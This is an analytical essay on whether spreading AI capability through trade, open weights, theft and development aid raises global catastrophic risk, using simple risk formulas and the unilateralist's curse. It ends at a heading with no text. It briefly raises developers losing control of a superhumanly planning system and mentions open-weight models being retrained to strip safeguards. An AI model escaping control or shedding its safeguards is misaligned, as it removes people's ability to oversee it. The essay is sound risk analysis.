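# Does spreading AI capability to more countries raise or lower global catastrophic risk?

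## What spreading AI capability means and how it could bear on global catastrophe

Diffusion is the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) capability to more countries, through trade, free release, theft, imitation or aid. Very few countries now hold much of that capability. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of forty experts that the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025, reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Many governments, and the UN itself, want the gap to narrow. Narrowing it might be fair or good for growth, but that does not settle whether it would make a worldwide disaster more or less likely.

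Some diffusion is deliberate. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. GovAI lists three ways to do this: providing resources such as computing power or data, opening up access to AI systems, or passing on part of the profits. Sharing money carries less direct danger than sharing chips, and GovAI warns that some of the options could raise certain global risks. Capacity building, the term that development agencies prefer, is aid that gives a country skills, data, computing power or institutions for AI.

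### How bad a global catastrophe has to be

Global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or seriously harms people worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic or the collapse of critical systems in many countries. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species* that the term has no single precise definition, and writers who want one usually pick a threshold. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković chose roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage in a 2008 book they edited, according to a review by Baum (2009). *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) uses a much higher threshold, which ScienceAlert reports as the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population or something of comparable impact.

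A tenth of the world's population is now more than 800 million people, about eighty times the lower threshold of 10 million deaths. ÓhÉigeartaigh collects estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 17.4 million to 100 million people, or 1 to 5% of everyone alive, so it counts as a global catastrophe only under the lower threshold. The $10 trillion threshold also matters for AI, because an attack that shut down power and payments in many countries could cause that much damage with far fewer than 10 million deaths.

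Baum gives the usual definition of risk as probability multiplied by magnitude. With magnitudes like these, even tiny probabilities matter. A policy that raised the chance of an event that kills 10 million people by one in 10,000 would add 1,000 expected deaths, and no record of past disasters would reveal the increase.

ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three ways AI could cause a global catastrophe. People could use AI to fight more destructive wars, or it could help to escalate a military crisis. AI could advance other sciences, including biology, faster than people learn to govern them. Or developers could lose control of a system that plans better than humans do, though many leading researchers consider that outcome highly unlikely. Proliferation is the kind of diffusion that spreads capabilities that could cause a catastrophe in ways like these. Much diffusion is not proliferation. A program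 that reads eye scans, for example, doesn't help anyone make a pathogen, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

### What a country receives when it receives AI

A model is a program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, the developer runs text, images or code through the program and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. This takes computing power, or compute, which in practice means many specialised chips and the electricity to run them. The trained weights are stored as a file. Answering a question with the finished model takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, so someone who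 could never have produced the file may still be able to use it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the best models correctly answered 36% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, in 2023 and now answer around 95%. A frontier model from 2023 is therefore unremarkable today, and a rule that restricts "frontier models" covers a different set of abilities each year.

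Five levels of access differ in what the holder can do and in whether the supplier can later take it back.

| Level of access | Example | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Using an application | A farmer asks a phone app about drought, pests and crop prices | Usually yes, unless the app runs entirely on the phone |
| 2. Hosted access to a model | A local software firm pays for an interface to a model that stays on the provider's computers | Yes, at once |
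| 3. Running and adapting open weights | A university downloads a model and trains it further on a national language | No |
| 4. Owning large computing capacity | A government builds a national data centre full of AI chips | In part: the chips stay, but the supplier can refuse repairs and replacements |
| 5. Building frontier models | A laboratory such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, trains its own | No, though suppliers can cut off chips for the next model |

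Hosted access and open weights differ most sharply in how much control the developer keeps. The developer of a closed model can limit misuse better than anyone else, although the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI judges even that ability insufficient at present. The developer of an open-weight model has almost no control over misuse, because it cannot see who uses the model and others can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The same lack of control attracts governments that fear dependence on foreigners, because they can keep sensitive data at home and no company abroad can revoke their access.

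At the fourth level, much depends on who owns the hardware. A donor that lends computing time on machines in its own territory can quickly withdraw it, so the recipient may not count it as capacity at all. Countries also need not reach the levels in order. A university can run open-weight models in a country with no large data centre, and a ministry can own a data centre but use it only for weather forecasts.

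The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI distinguishes access to AI from adoption, which means fitting AI into real workflows and decisions. It finds that adoption requires skills, data and organisational change as well as access. This probably applies to harmful uses too, though less strictly. A lone attacker must retrain himself and still needs materials and some practical skill, but he does not have to retrain thousands of people, as a health service must before AI improves its disease surveillance.

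### Misuse, accident and structure

Researchers often sort the dangers of AI by how the harm arises. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) distinguish three kinds of risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Misuse risk comes from people who use AI unethically, most clearly those who mean harm. Accident risk comes from systems that behave in unintended ways. Structural risk arises when AI changes the circumstances in which people act, so that even competent, well-meaning decision-makers feel pushed toward dangerous choices.

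They added the third kind because the other two cover only the last step in the causal chain. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Mobilisation by rail ran on interlocking timetables, which forced governments to decide quickly and to mobilise fully or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped start and widen the war, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. A risk is misuse or accident if changing the behaviour of one malicious person or careless engineer would greatly lower the danger, and structural if the danger would stay about the same.

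These kinds of risk can overlap. After an Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe attribute that decision to pressure on the engineers, who feared that an overly sensitive braking system would look bad beside competitors' cars and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

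Wider access to AI affects each kind of risk differently. It affects misuse directly, because policies against misuse try to change a malicious individual's motives, incentives and access. If more people have a dangerous tool and the same share of them mean harm, then more people who mean harm have it.

The risk of accidents depends on who runs the system and who supervises it. A transfer puts the same model into new settings, some of which are harder to supervise. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports. A transfer that included trained evaluators could instead lower the risk.

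It is hardest to tell whether the structural effects raise or lower risk. Two of the questions Zwetsloot and Dafoe would ask about any technology bear on diffusion: whether it yields dual-use capabilities (those with both civil and harmful uses) that spread easily, and whether it makes competition look winner-take-all. A newly capable state might join a race to build the strongest systems, or might see less need to. Concentrating capability in a few firms and countries is also a structural danger, because it could help an authoritarian government entrench itself. Structures can also improve. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, as a case in which states held off a shared danger because they saw that all would gain.

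### More countries and more people

Spreading AI to more countries carries different dangers from spreading it to more people, though the two are easily confused in arguments about diffusion. States have run the large weapons programmes. Several leading states developed biological weapons on a major scale in the past, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes, and some may be doing so secretly now. A state has laboratories, money and time, but others can threaten its population and territory in return. Criminal groups mostly want income, and a global catastrophe would not increase it, but they may sell tools to someone with other aims or lose control of what they release.

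Few small groups or individuals want mass death, but some do. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to kill everyone except its own few thousand members, tried to make an anthrax weapon and carried out nerve-agent attacks, but it had no means of killing on that scale. ÓhÉigeartaigh worries that progress in biology reduces the money, expertise and equipment needed for such killing, and so may in future put it within a small group's reach.

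A transfer to a government need not reach any of these people. If a health ministry contracts for hosted access, its staff get accounts that the provider can close. A national data centre with guards and a list of approved users adds to what the state can do but little to what a cult can do, unless someone steals from it or talks their way in. By contrast, anyone with suitable hardware can download open weights in any country, including countries that no donor has ever counted as recipients. Over a billion people already use conversational AI every week, so it may hardly matter to a lone individual which country the nearest data centre belongs to.

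The number of countries with AI capability is therefore a poor measure of danger. A single release of model weights from a country that has long had frontier laboratories could give a capability to more dangerous actors than ten government data centres would.

### Adding up the change

The effects of a transfer run in both directions, and the whole question can be put as a sum:

*Net change in risk = (change in misuse + change in oversight failure + change in racing) − (gain in resilience + gain in cooperation + gain in checks on power)*

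Each term is a change in the chance of a global catastrophe over some fixed period, and any term may be negative. Oversight failure covers accidents, while racing, cooperation and checks on power are structural. Resilience, the ability to contain a harmful event or recover from it, helps whatever the cause. Because the kinds of risk overlap, the sum should count each effect only once. For example, if a state skips safety tests to catch up with a rival, the effect belongs under racing or oversight failure, not both.

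All the terms are measured against what would have happened without the transfer. Marginal risk is the risk that the transfer adds. If a donor pays for a university to run an open-weight model that any student there could already download, the marginal risk of misuse is close to zero, however dangerous the model is. If the donor hands over weights that nobody outside one company had held, nearly all the risk is marginal. A transfer that only makes a dangerous capability widely available a year earlier than it would have been anyway still shortens the adaptation buffer by a year. This buffer is the time between the capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when others can prepare defences.

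People apply this test less often to the benefits, though it applies just as strictly to them. A country that would have bought the same service from another supplier gains no resilience from receiving it as a gift. A country that is refused the service may turn to a supplier that asks for fewer safeguards, or start building its own.

Strictly, the formula should multiply by a factor for resilience rather than subtract it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, treat protection as a series of layers: people can try to prevent a harmful event and, if that fails, respond before it becomes global. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance that somebody starts a dangerous outbreak in a given decade is 2% and the chance that it then goes global is 10%, which makes the overall risk 0.2%. If a transfer of AI raises the first figure to 2.5% but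 also improves disease surveillance enough to lower the second to 7%, the risk falls to 0.175%, even though attacks have become more likely. If surveillance lowers the second figure only to 9%, the risk rises to 0.225%. The break-even point is 8%, and no one can measure either probability that precisely.

Better numbers are also unlikely to arrive in time. On the narrower question of whether an engineered pathogen will cause human extinction over the coming century, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports expert estimates ranging from "extremely low" to 1 in 30. On AI generally, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns that governments that wait for solid evidence may decide too late for the decision to be useful. For most transfers, then, the best anyone can do is judge whether each term raises or lowers the risk and which terms are large.

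Views on these questions fall into two broad camps. One would restrict the spread of the most capable models, their weights and the chips that train them, because its members expect each new holder to increase the chance of a cross-border disaster. The other would spread capability widely and focus on defences, because its members think it is more dangerous to exclude most countries, since that leaves them poorly able to protect themselves and concentrates power in the few that have the technology.

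## How AI capability spreads by itself and what development aid adds

Much of the spread of AI capability happens because training a model to any fixed standard keeps getting cheaper, so people who cannot afford it one year can afford it a few years later. This spread does not result from the decisions both camps mostly argue about, such as whether to sell a chip, release a model or pay for a data centre.

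### Why yesterday's capability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with a simple model. A developer spends an amount of money, *i*, on computing power for training. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, which can be written *H(i)*. The quality of the training algorithms, *A*, determines how good a model those operations produce. The model's performance, *p*, is then:

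*p = A(H(i))*

Both *H* and *A* improve over time. The number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the number of operations needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends would halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months.

Actual prices have fallen at about that rate. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost halved about every seven months.

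If costs kept falling this fast, a model that costs $100 million in computing to train today would cost $1 million in about three and a half years and $10,000 in a little over seven. But the pace may not hold. Most of the evidence comes from image recognition, and the language-model figure is a company's own claim. Even with cheap computing, a country would still need engineers who know how to use it.

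Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets everyone, including the leaders, get more from the same budget. Suppose a company with a huge budget, a smaller firm and an individual all want to build a model with some new ability, and at first none of them can. As training gets cheaper, the big company succeeds first, then the smaller firm, and eventually the individual can afford it too. By then the big company has far better models.

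A dangerous ability would probably spread in the same order, appearing first in a handful of companies that governments can identify and inspect, and later among people they cannot. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the interval, the adaptation buffer, to evaluate the models and prepare defences. Governments would have no such interval for some tools. AlphaFold, a specialised program that predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-3, so the cost of computing was never much of a barrier for biological tools of this kind.

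Leading developers keep raising their budgets, whereas the simple model holds each developer's budget constant. AI companies' investment in computing rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, over twenty times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. Leaders have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4. When leaders keep a training method secret, outsiders must rediscover it or hire someone who knows it, so the savings reach them later.

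The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by spending more on the problem. Some catastrophic uses may also have a point beyond which a better model hardly helps the attacker. If a model is good enough to help someone make a pathogen, a better model elsewhere protects people only if its owner can use it for defence. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this will always be possible, because even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

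### Copying is faster than rebuilding

Falling training costs would spread a capability over years, but a developer that publishes its model's weights spreads it in an afternoon, because others can then use the model without training their own. Meta released Llama 2's weights for research and commercial use in July 2023. By 2025, open-weight models made up more than half of the models on the market, according to the OECD's *AI Openness* (2025).

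How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the lag at 4 to 7 months for two Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks. On the figures above, training a comparable model would still cost half as much after six months. Downloading one removes the training cost and leaves only the cost of running it. For cyber tasks, free release therefore probably affects how long defenders have to prepare far more than cheaper training does.

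The lag on one kind of task is weak evidence of the lag on others. An open-weight model might be six months behind at finding software flaws and further behind at advising on laboratory work, or the reverse. The lag also depends on whether a few developers keep publishing weights. If they stopped, the models already released would stay in circulation, but newer capabilities would spread through theft, paid access or, more slowly, falling training costs.

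Theft is the least predictable of these routes. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and perhaps major terrorist groups to try to steal the weights of very capable models. A successful thief would avoid the cost of training and get a model its developer never meant to release.

Hosted access, whether paid or free, spreads fastest, though the provider keeps control. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while the World Wide Web took about fifteen years to bring the internet to a billion people. GovAI reports that people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's Llama 3.1.

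Governments also use these routes. According to a Tony Blair Institute report, Ukraine adapted Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, to create a national language model. Because the weights were already public, Ukraine did not need a donor to provide them.

### Why the top remains narrow

Despite this copying, the most advanced work is still done in very few places, partly because the United States and China lead in computing power and partly because a few companies dominate the supply chain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that a single company has 80% or more of the world market at several steps in that chain. ASML, in Europe, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC, in East Asia, manufactures the most advanced chips, and NVIDIA, in the United States, designs most AI chips. The three largest suppliers together have over 60% of the market in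 cloud computing, and the same is true of the specialised memory that AI chips need.

Private companies also produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. A government outside this group can run and adapt open weights, the third level of access, without anyone's permission. To own a large data centre or build a frontier model, it needs several foreign companies to sell to it, and often needs permission from those companies' governments.

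Even the supply of open-weight models depends on a few countries. The OECD places the United States, China and France at the forefront of developing them, and more than half of the companies that provide foundation models (large general models that others build on) are in the United States. A country may therefore be able to use AI without being able to replace its supplier. The panel adds that developers increasingly need access to frontier models to produce the next generation, which would help the leaders stay ahead.

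The two effects Pilz and colleagues describe explain how AI use can spread this widely while AI development stays concentrated. A ministry that downloads last year's model is much better off than it would be with no model, but it may be no closer to the leading companies, which have spent the year building a better one.

### When sharing would be redundant

Deliberate sharing may achieve little if markets would spread AI's benefits widely and quickly anyway. GovAI lists this first among five challenges to benefit sharing. Companies have reasons to sell to poorer countries, where populations and incomes are growing, and software crosses borders more easily than machinery.

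GovAI also gives reasons to doubt that markets will do enough to spread AI. Many people in poorer countries have neither the devices nor the reliable internet connection they need to use it. Some economic analyses suggest that rich countries could benefit more, or sooner, and pull further ahead. Even if the market would eventually deliver a benefit, aid might deliver it years earlier.

The same argument applies to risk. A donor cannot consistently claim that its programme transforms what people in a country can do but makes no difference to the harm they could do. But a programme may change some abilities much more than others, so the risk depends on what exactly the donor gives.

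GovAI's three kinds of sharing differ sharply here:

- **Resources for development.** Besides data and computing power, donors can share technical staff and knowledge of training methods. Data on crop diseases would be close to harmless. An unpublished training method could help a recipient close part of the gap with the frontier, and markets would not supply it.
- **Access to finished systems.** A donor can pay for applications or hosted access, or support open models. Usually the recipient could have got the same systems from the developer, at a price.
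- **Money.** A recipient government could still spend it on chips.

Skills and institutions spread less readily than models. Badr Jafar, an envoy of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) for business and philanthropy, told a meeting in New York on AI in developing countries, "An AI model can cross a border in seconds. Trust, skills and institutions cannot" (Gulf News, 2026). If he is right, aid is most likely to add something that would not spread by itself when it pays for training, local data and competent regulators.

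### What aid programmes pay for

Donors often describe AI aid as help with using the technology, while security researchers worry about transfers of frontier capability. The main programmes' plans mostly fit the donors' description, although they do not rule out developing new models.

The largest proposal is a $3 billion global fund, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Anews, a Turkish news outlet, the fund would help developing countries with skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems", a term that could cover anything from start-ups to regulators. In November he still described the fund as a proposal, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026).

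Guterres's report to the UN General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), had described in more detail what such money might buy. It sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity and gives the next step for each.

| Tier | What the country has | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Nascent | Weak connectivity, unstable electricity, very few experts | A minimum of computing, data and skills, and the ability to reuse existing models |
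| 1. Experimenters | Basic computing in universities or government, and some pilot projects | More computing and useful applications in priority sectors |
| 2. Ready | A national data centre or similar machines, and some start-ups | Larger computing and data infrastructure, and money for growing firms |
| 3. Enabled | AI in wide use, with national computing platforms and advanced cloud services | The capacity to train large models and do frontier research |
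| 4. Developers | Companies and laboratories that build foundation models | Research and partnerships across borders |

Training large models appears only at the step from tier 3 to tier 4. Aid belongs mostly in tiers 0 and 1, where returns are too low to attract enough private investment. For countries in these tiers, the United Nations suggests a small amount of local computing and some cloud services, financed by taxes, philanthropy or aid. It recommends open and shared models so that people in poor countries can adapt existing systems rather than build new ones.

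In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. A grant to a government with no strategy, no reliable electricity and at most a few specialists will probably not produce a frontier AI laboratory.

Still, the tiers lead up to frontier development, and the same document counts designing new models among the skills that countries need. Some graduates of a course on adapting models will know enough to help build a new one. They may also emigrate. The UN wants incentives for them to stay, but the largest clusters and many of the best-paid jobs are elsewhere, so some training aid may supply engineers to the countries that already lead.

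The UN also supports a network for AI capacity building, which had 27 centres in five regions by November 2026, according to WAM. Fourteen countries had nominated institutions by the time of the New Delhi summit, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. They included Guinea, Rwanda, and Trinidad and Tobago, as well as India and China. Cooperation among members with such unequal AI capability could pass knowledge about building models to countries that lack it, but it could equally consist of courses for civil servants. The number of centres doesn't show which kind of cooperation is taking place.

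The scientific panel addressed the choice more directly in a November 2026 brief on capacity building. It advised that countries can use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build their own, and that frontier models are not the only route to AI capacity. *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes the panel as recommending narrower systems for specific tasks and open-weight models adapted to local needs. The panel also found that a country can adapt a language model at modest cost with open weights, rented computing and carefully chosen local data. It judged that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value, although they attract the least investment.

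The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN Innovation Network, adds that applications built for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. It also describes test sets that native speakers develop to check how a system behaves in a country's own languages. A country that follows this advice would move from the first level of access to the third and stay there. Xinhua reports the panel's view that countries could avoid many AI risks this way and still share in the benefits. This is plausible for accidents with the systems they deploy themselves, but the approach doesn't protect them from an attacker abroad who uses a stronger model.

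Smaller programmes follow a similar pattern. The UN Development Programme has begun a pilot with the DFINITY Foundation, a Swiss organisation, to let five governments test AI applications while controlling where their data is stored. One possible use is analysing the medical records of 200,000 patients. These details come from *UN to Launch Program to Reduce Countries' Reliance on US AI Technologies* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that relays a report by the American news site Axios.

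The pilot gives governments no frontier capability, but it could change who can stop misuse, because a foreign cloud company that loses a government as a customer may no longer see how that government uses AI. This probably matters little to global catastrophic risk when the AI is used for hospital records. It would matter more if the same arrangement were later used to run a model with dangerous abilities.

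Philanthropists talk mostly about gaps that companies leave. Gulf News reports that a white paper launched at the New York meeting suggested they fund datasets in local languages, independent evaluation, shared infrastructure and technical skills. Speech recognition shows the need for language data, since leading systems had error rates below 6% in English and above 60% in Yoruba, a West African language. The UAE and the Gates Foundation have a partnership called AIM for Scale, and the UAE runs a separate AI for Development initiative for Africa.

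Critics of the UN also say its programmes promote adoption, but they consider that a fault. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that the UN treats adoption as a condition of development and favours private investment and AI's spread into emerging markets. The author fears that poorer countries will become more reliant on others. This dependence could lower catastrophic risk by making users easier for a supplier to cut off, but it could also raise the risk by giving the supplier more power.

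So most AI aid probably pays for using and adapting existing models. But the evidence is proposals, advice and announcements, and a record of actual spending by purpose would be much stronger. Such a record is most needed for "affordable computing", which could mean a few servers in a university or a cluster large enough to train substantial models.

### How far $3 billion would go

The size of the proposed fund also limits what it could transfer. The entire fund would equal about 0.4% of the capital spending that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned for 2026, which Tom's Hardware put at about $725 billion. It would also be little more than 1% of the $258.7 billion of venture capital that went to AI in 2025, a figure that Gulf News takes from the philanthropy white paper.

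A UN trade and development agency counts 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. If they shared the fund equally, each would receive about $25 million. That could pay for a useful national programme of courses, datasets and rented computing, but it is about a quarter of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train in 2023, not counting staff, failed experiments or a building.

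Spent in one place, the fund's $3 billion would have paid for thirty training runs at GPT-4's reported cost. Frontier training has since become more expensive, and how many runs the money would buy today depends on how fast costs have risen. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that large developers double their training spending every two years. At that rate, a run would cost about $280 million in 2026, and the fund would cover ten. If costs had instead kept rising as steeply as they did from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a run would cost over $2 billion and the fund would cover only one.

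| How the money is divided | Amount each receives | Compared with GPT-4's reported training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 118 countries | About $25 million | A quarter |
| 27 centres | About $110 million | Slightly more |
| Five regional hubs | $600 million | Six times |
| One project | $3 billion | Thirty times |

These comparisons only illustrate scale, since nobody has proposed spending the whole fund on computing. But they show that how the money is divided matters as much as the total. If it were split equally among countries, every recipient would remain far below the frontier. Five hubs that spent everything on computing hardware could probably reproduce the frontier of 2023, but open-weight models already offer much of that capability for free.

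### Where the pattern breaks

Shared computing is the main exception within aid. The scientific panel observes that developing AI now takes so much data, money, energy and computing that coalitions of countries may have to pool them, and it suggests the proposed global fund could help. A pooled centre would save money and give small countries machines none could afford alone. It would also be the form of aid most likely to make large-scale training possible.

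The risk of proliferation from a pooled centre would depend on its size and its users. The UN wants each country's basic computing infrastructure to be open to both private companies and public bodies. That makes sense for local firms, but an operator that rents to anyone needs to know who its customers are and roughly what they are running. Ten thousand small jobs that adapt language models need different supervision from one job that occupies the entire cluster for three months.

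Commercial deals with richer states are a larger exception, and development aid has little to do with them. The panel describes a growing market for sovereign AI infrastructure (data centres kept within a country's own borders), in which major economies are investing. In early 2025 GovAI counted the United States and China as the main frontier states but noted that companies in France, Canada and the UAE were also pursuing frontier capabilities. Such countries can buy chips, hire researchers and pay for electricity without a donor. A new frontier developer is much more likely to appear in one of them than in a country that has just used a UN grant to set up its first AI centre.

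A state that buys chips commercially could also provide aid by letting poorer partners use them. At the New York meeting, participants discussed how the UAE's computing capacity, research institutions and capital could support AI development elsewhere. In such an arrangement, the company that sold the chips would have approved the state as a customer but might not know who else would use them.

Governments with frontier companies have mixed motives. GovAI notes that American officials have wanted other countries to adopt American AI to counter rivals' influence, while export controls on advanced chips slow the spread of the same technology. A chip sale that a government approves for strategic reasons may transfer far more capability than anything in its aid budget, so counting only aid would leave out such transfers.

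### What this means for marginal risk

When a capability is already on its way to a recipient, a transfer mainly changes the date on which it arrives. If *r* is the extra chance of a global catastrophe in each year that these recipients have the capability, a rough estimate is:

*Marginal risk = r × years by which the transfer brings the capability forward*

As an invented example, suppose that a group's access to a model adds 1 in 100,000 to the annual risk. A donor that provides the model four months before the group would have downloaded it anyway adds about 1 in 300,000. A developer that releases weights half a year before anyone else would have published something similar gives earlier access to everyone in the world with suitable hardware, including whoever is most likely to misuse them, so *r* could be far higher.

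The estimate assumes that aid only brings forward the date at which a country gets a capability. That assumption is reasonable for model weights, which can be copied endlessly, but not for computing power. A thousand extra chips let their owner run more copies of a model, or do more retraining, for as long as the chips last, even if the same model is free to everyone. The marginal risk of a data centre therefore depends on how much computing power its users could have bought or rented without help.

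Development aid makes a real difference when it provides training, local data and support for regulators, because these don't spread by themselves. Most of what it adds has little effect on catastrophic risk. A better Yoruba speech recogniser, for example, helps patients talk to a clinic and is of almost no use to an attacker. Training in general engineering is less clear-cut, since someone who can adapt a model to recognise crop diseases may also be able to remove another model's safeguards. They could also learn to do this from public material, so the aid probably adds only a small amount of risk.

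Aid could also spread capability indirectly, by raising demand for open-weight models. If dozens of governments build their services on these models, developers gain customers for support, hosting and chips, which gives them a reason to keep releasing weights. A programme that never hands over a dangerous model could therefore still help make one freely available sooner. This effect would be hard to measure, and the programmes are so small compared with the commercial market that they may have little influence on developers.

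Three kinds of aid therefore most deserve a security review: unpublished model weights, private knowledge of how to train frontier models, and computing clusters large enough for serious training. These are a small part of what donors plan, and most recipients would not get any of them soon without help.

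## More people and states able to misuse AI

Security researchers want reviews of this kind because one holder of a dangerous capability might be able to harm everyone else. Each transfer adds holders, and some of the new holders will be malicious or reckless, as some members of any large group are. For a few kinds of harm, one such holder is enough, so the chance of a catastrophe rises with the number of holders even if almost all of them are careful.

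If a thousand more people own ordinary weapons such as rifles, some of them may shoot someone, but none of them can kill a million people. A pathogen, however, copies itself, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out, so a small release can grow into a worldwide disaster.

### Counting the holders

Suppose that each holder has the same small chance, *p*, of causing a global catastrophe in a given year, and that holders act independently. The chance that one holder causes no catastrophe is 1 − *p*. Multiplying that figure by itself for all *n* holders gives the chance that nobody causes one, and the rest is the chance that somebody does:

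*Chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

An invented *p* of 0.1% a year gives these results:

| Holders | Chance in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 190 (roughly every country) | 17% | 85% |

When the risk is small, it is close to *n* × *p*, so ten times as many holders means nearly ten times the risk. But the risk depends just as much on *p*, which nobody has measured. If *p* were one in a million, 190 holders would produce a yearly risk of only about 0.02%.

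Holders of AI capability also differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose that 189 countries each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe and one country has a 1% chance. The total risk is then about 1.02%. A policy that excluded a hundred of the safer countries but not the dangerous one would lower the total by only 0.01 percentage points, while excluding just the dangerous one would lower it to about 0.02%.

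The people and states that hold this capability also do not act independently. If all of them would attack only in the same circumstances, such as a world war, the yearly chance of at least one attack would stay near 0.1% however many holders there were, but when attacks came, many would come at once. Imitation, by contrast, could make further attacks more likely, because one group's success could show others what is possible.

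The count itself is often wrong too, since it should already include everyone who can download a dangerous open-weight model. What a transfer adds depends on how far it changes each holder's *p*. For small risks:

*Added risk ≈ the sum, over everyone affected, of (p with the transfer − p without it)*

Suppose 20 existing holders each have a yearly *p* of 0.1%, and a donor gives a model to ten more governments. Counting holders alone, the yearly risk rises by one percentage point, from 2% to 3%. But if the ten governments could already have downloaded a slightly weaker model that gave each of them a *p* of 0.09%, the transfer adds only 0.01 percentage points per government, or 0.1 points in all, a tenth of the first estimate.

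The added risk is much larger if the donor hands over unpublished weights and somebody leaks them. If the leak gives 1,000 capable people each a new 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe, it adds about one percentage point of risk, ten times as much as the governments added.

### Holders who mean well

More holders of AI capability can be dangerous even if none of them is malicious. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several agents who all want the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on its own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is best. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may well have overpaid because everyone else thought the item was worth less. In the same way,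 the agent who takes a risky step is usually the one who most underestimates the harm.

Suppose ten laboratories have similar models whose weights would be harmful to publish, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. With two laboratories it is 19%. Once one laboratory has published its weights, the others cannot recall them.

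Schubert (2022), in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives other examples, including a single nation using geoengineering against climate change and the people who introduced rabbits to Australia. He suggests that members of a group could decide jointly, consult each other before acting, or defer to the others' views.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes the idea, saying that even Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support a rule of conformity. Many reforms began with people who ignored the prevailing opinion. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is not a flaw of all agents, and that those who allow for their own fallibility suffer less from it. If each of the ten laboratories cut its chance of error to 1%, the chance of a harmful release would fall to about 10%, but a laboratory that needs publicity or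 customers has less reason to be that careful.

As AI spreads, the unilateralist's curse applies mainly at the top level of access, because a country that starts to build frontier models adds another decision-maker who can publish one. Buying hosted access does not give a country that ability.

### Who has misused AI so far

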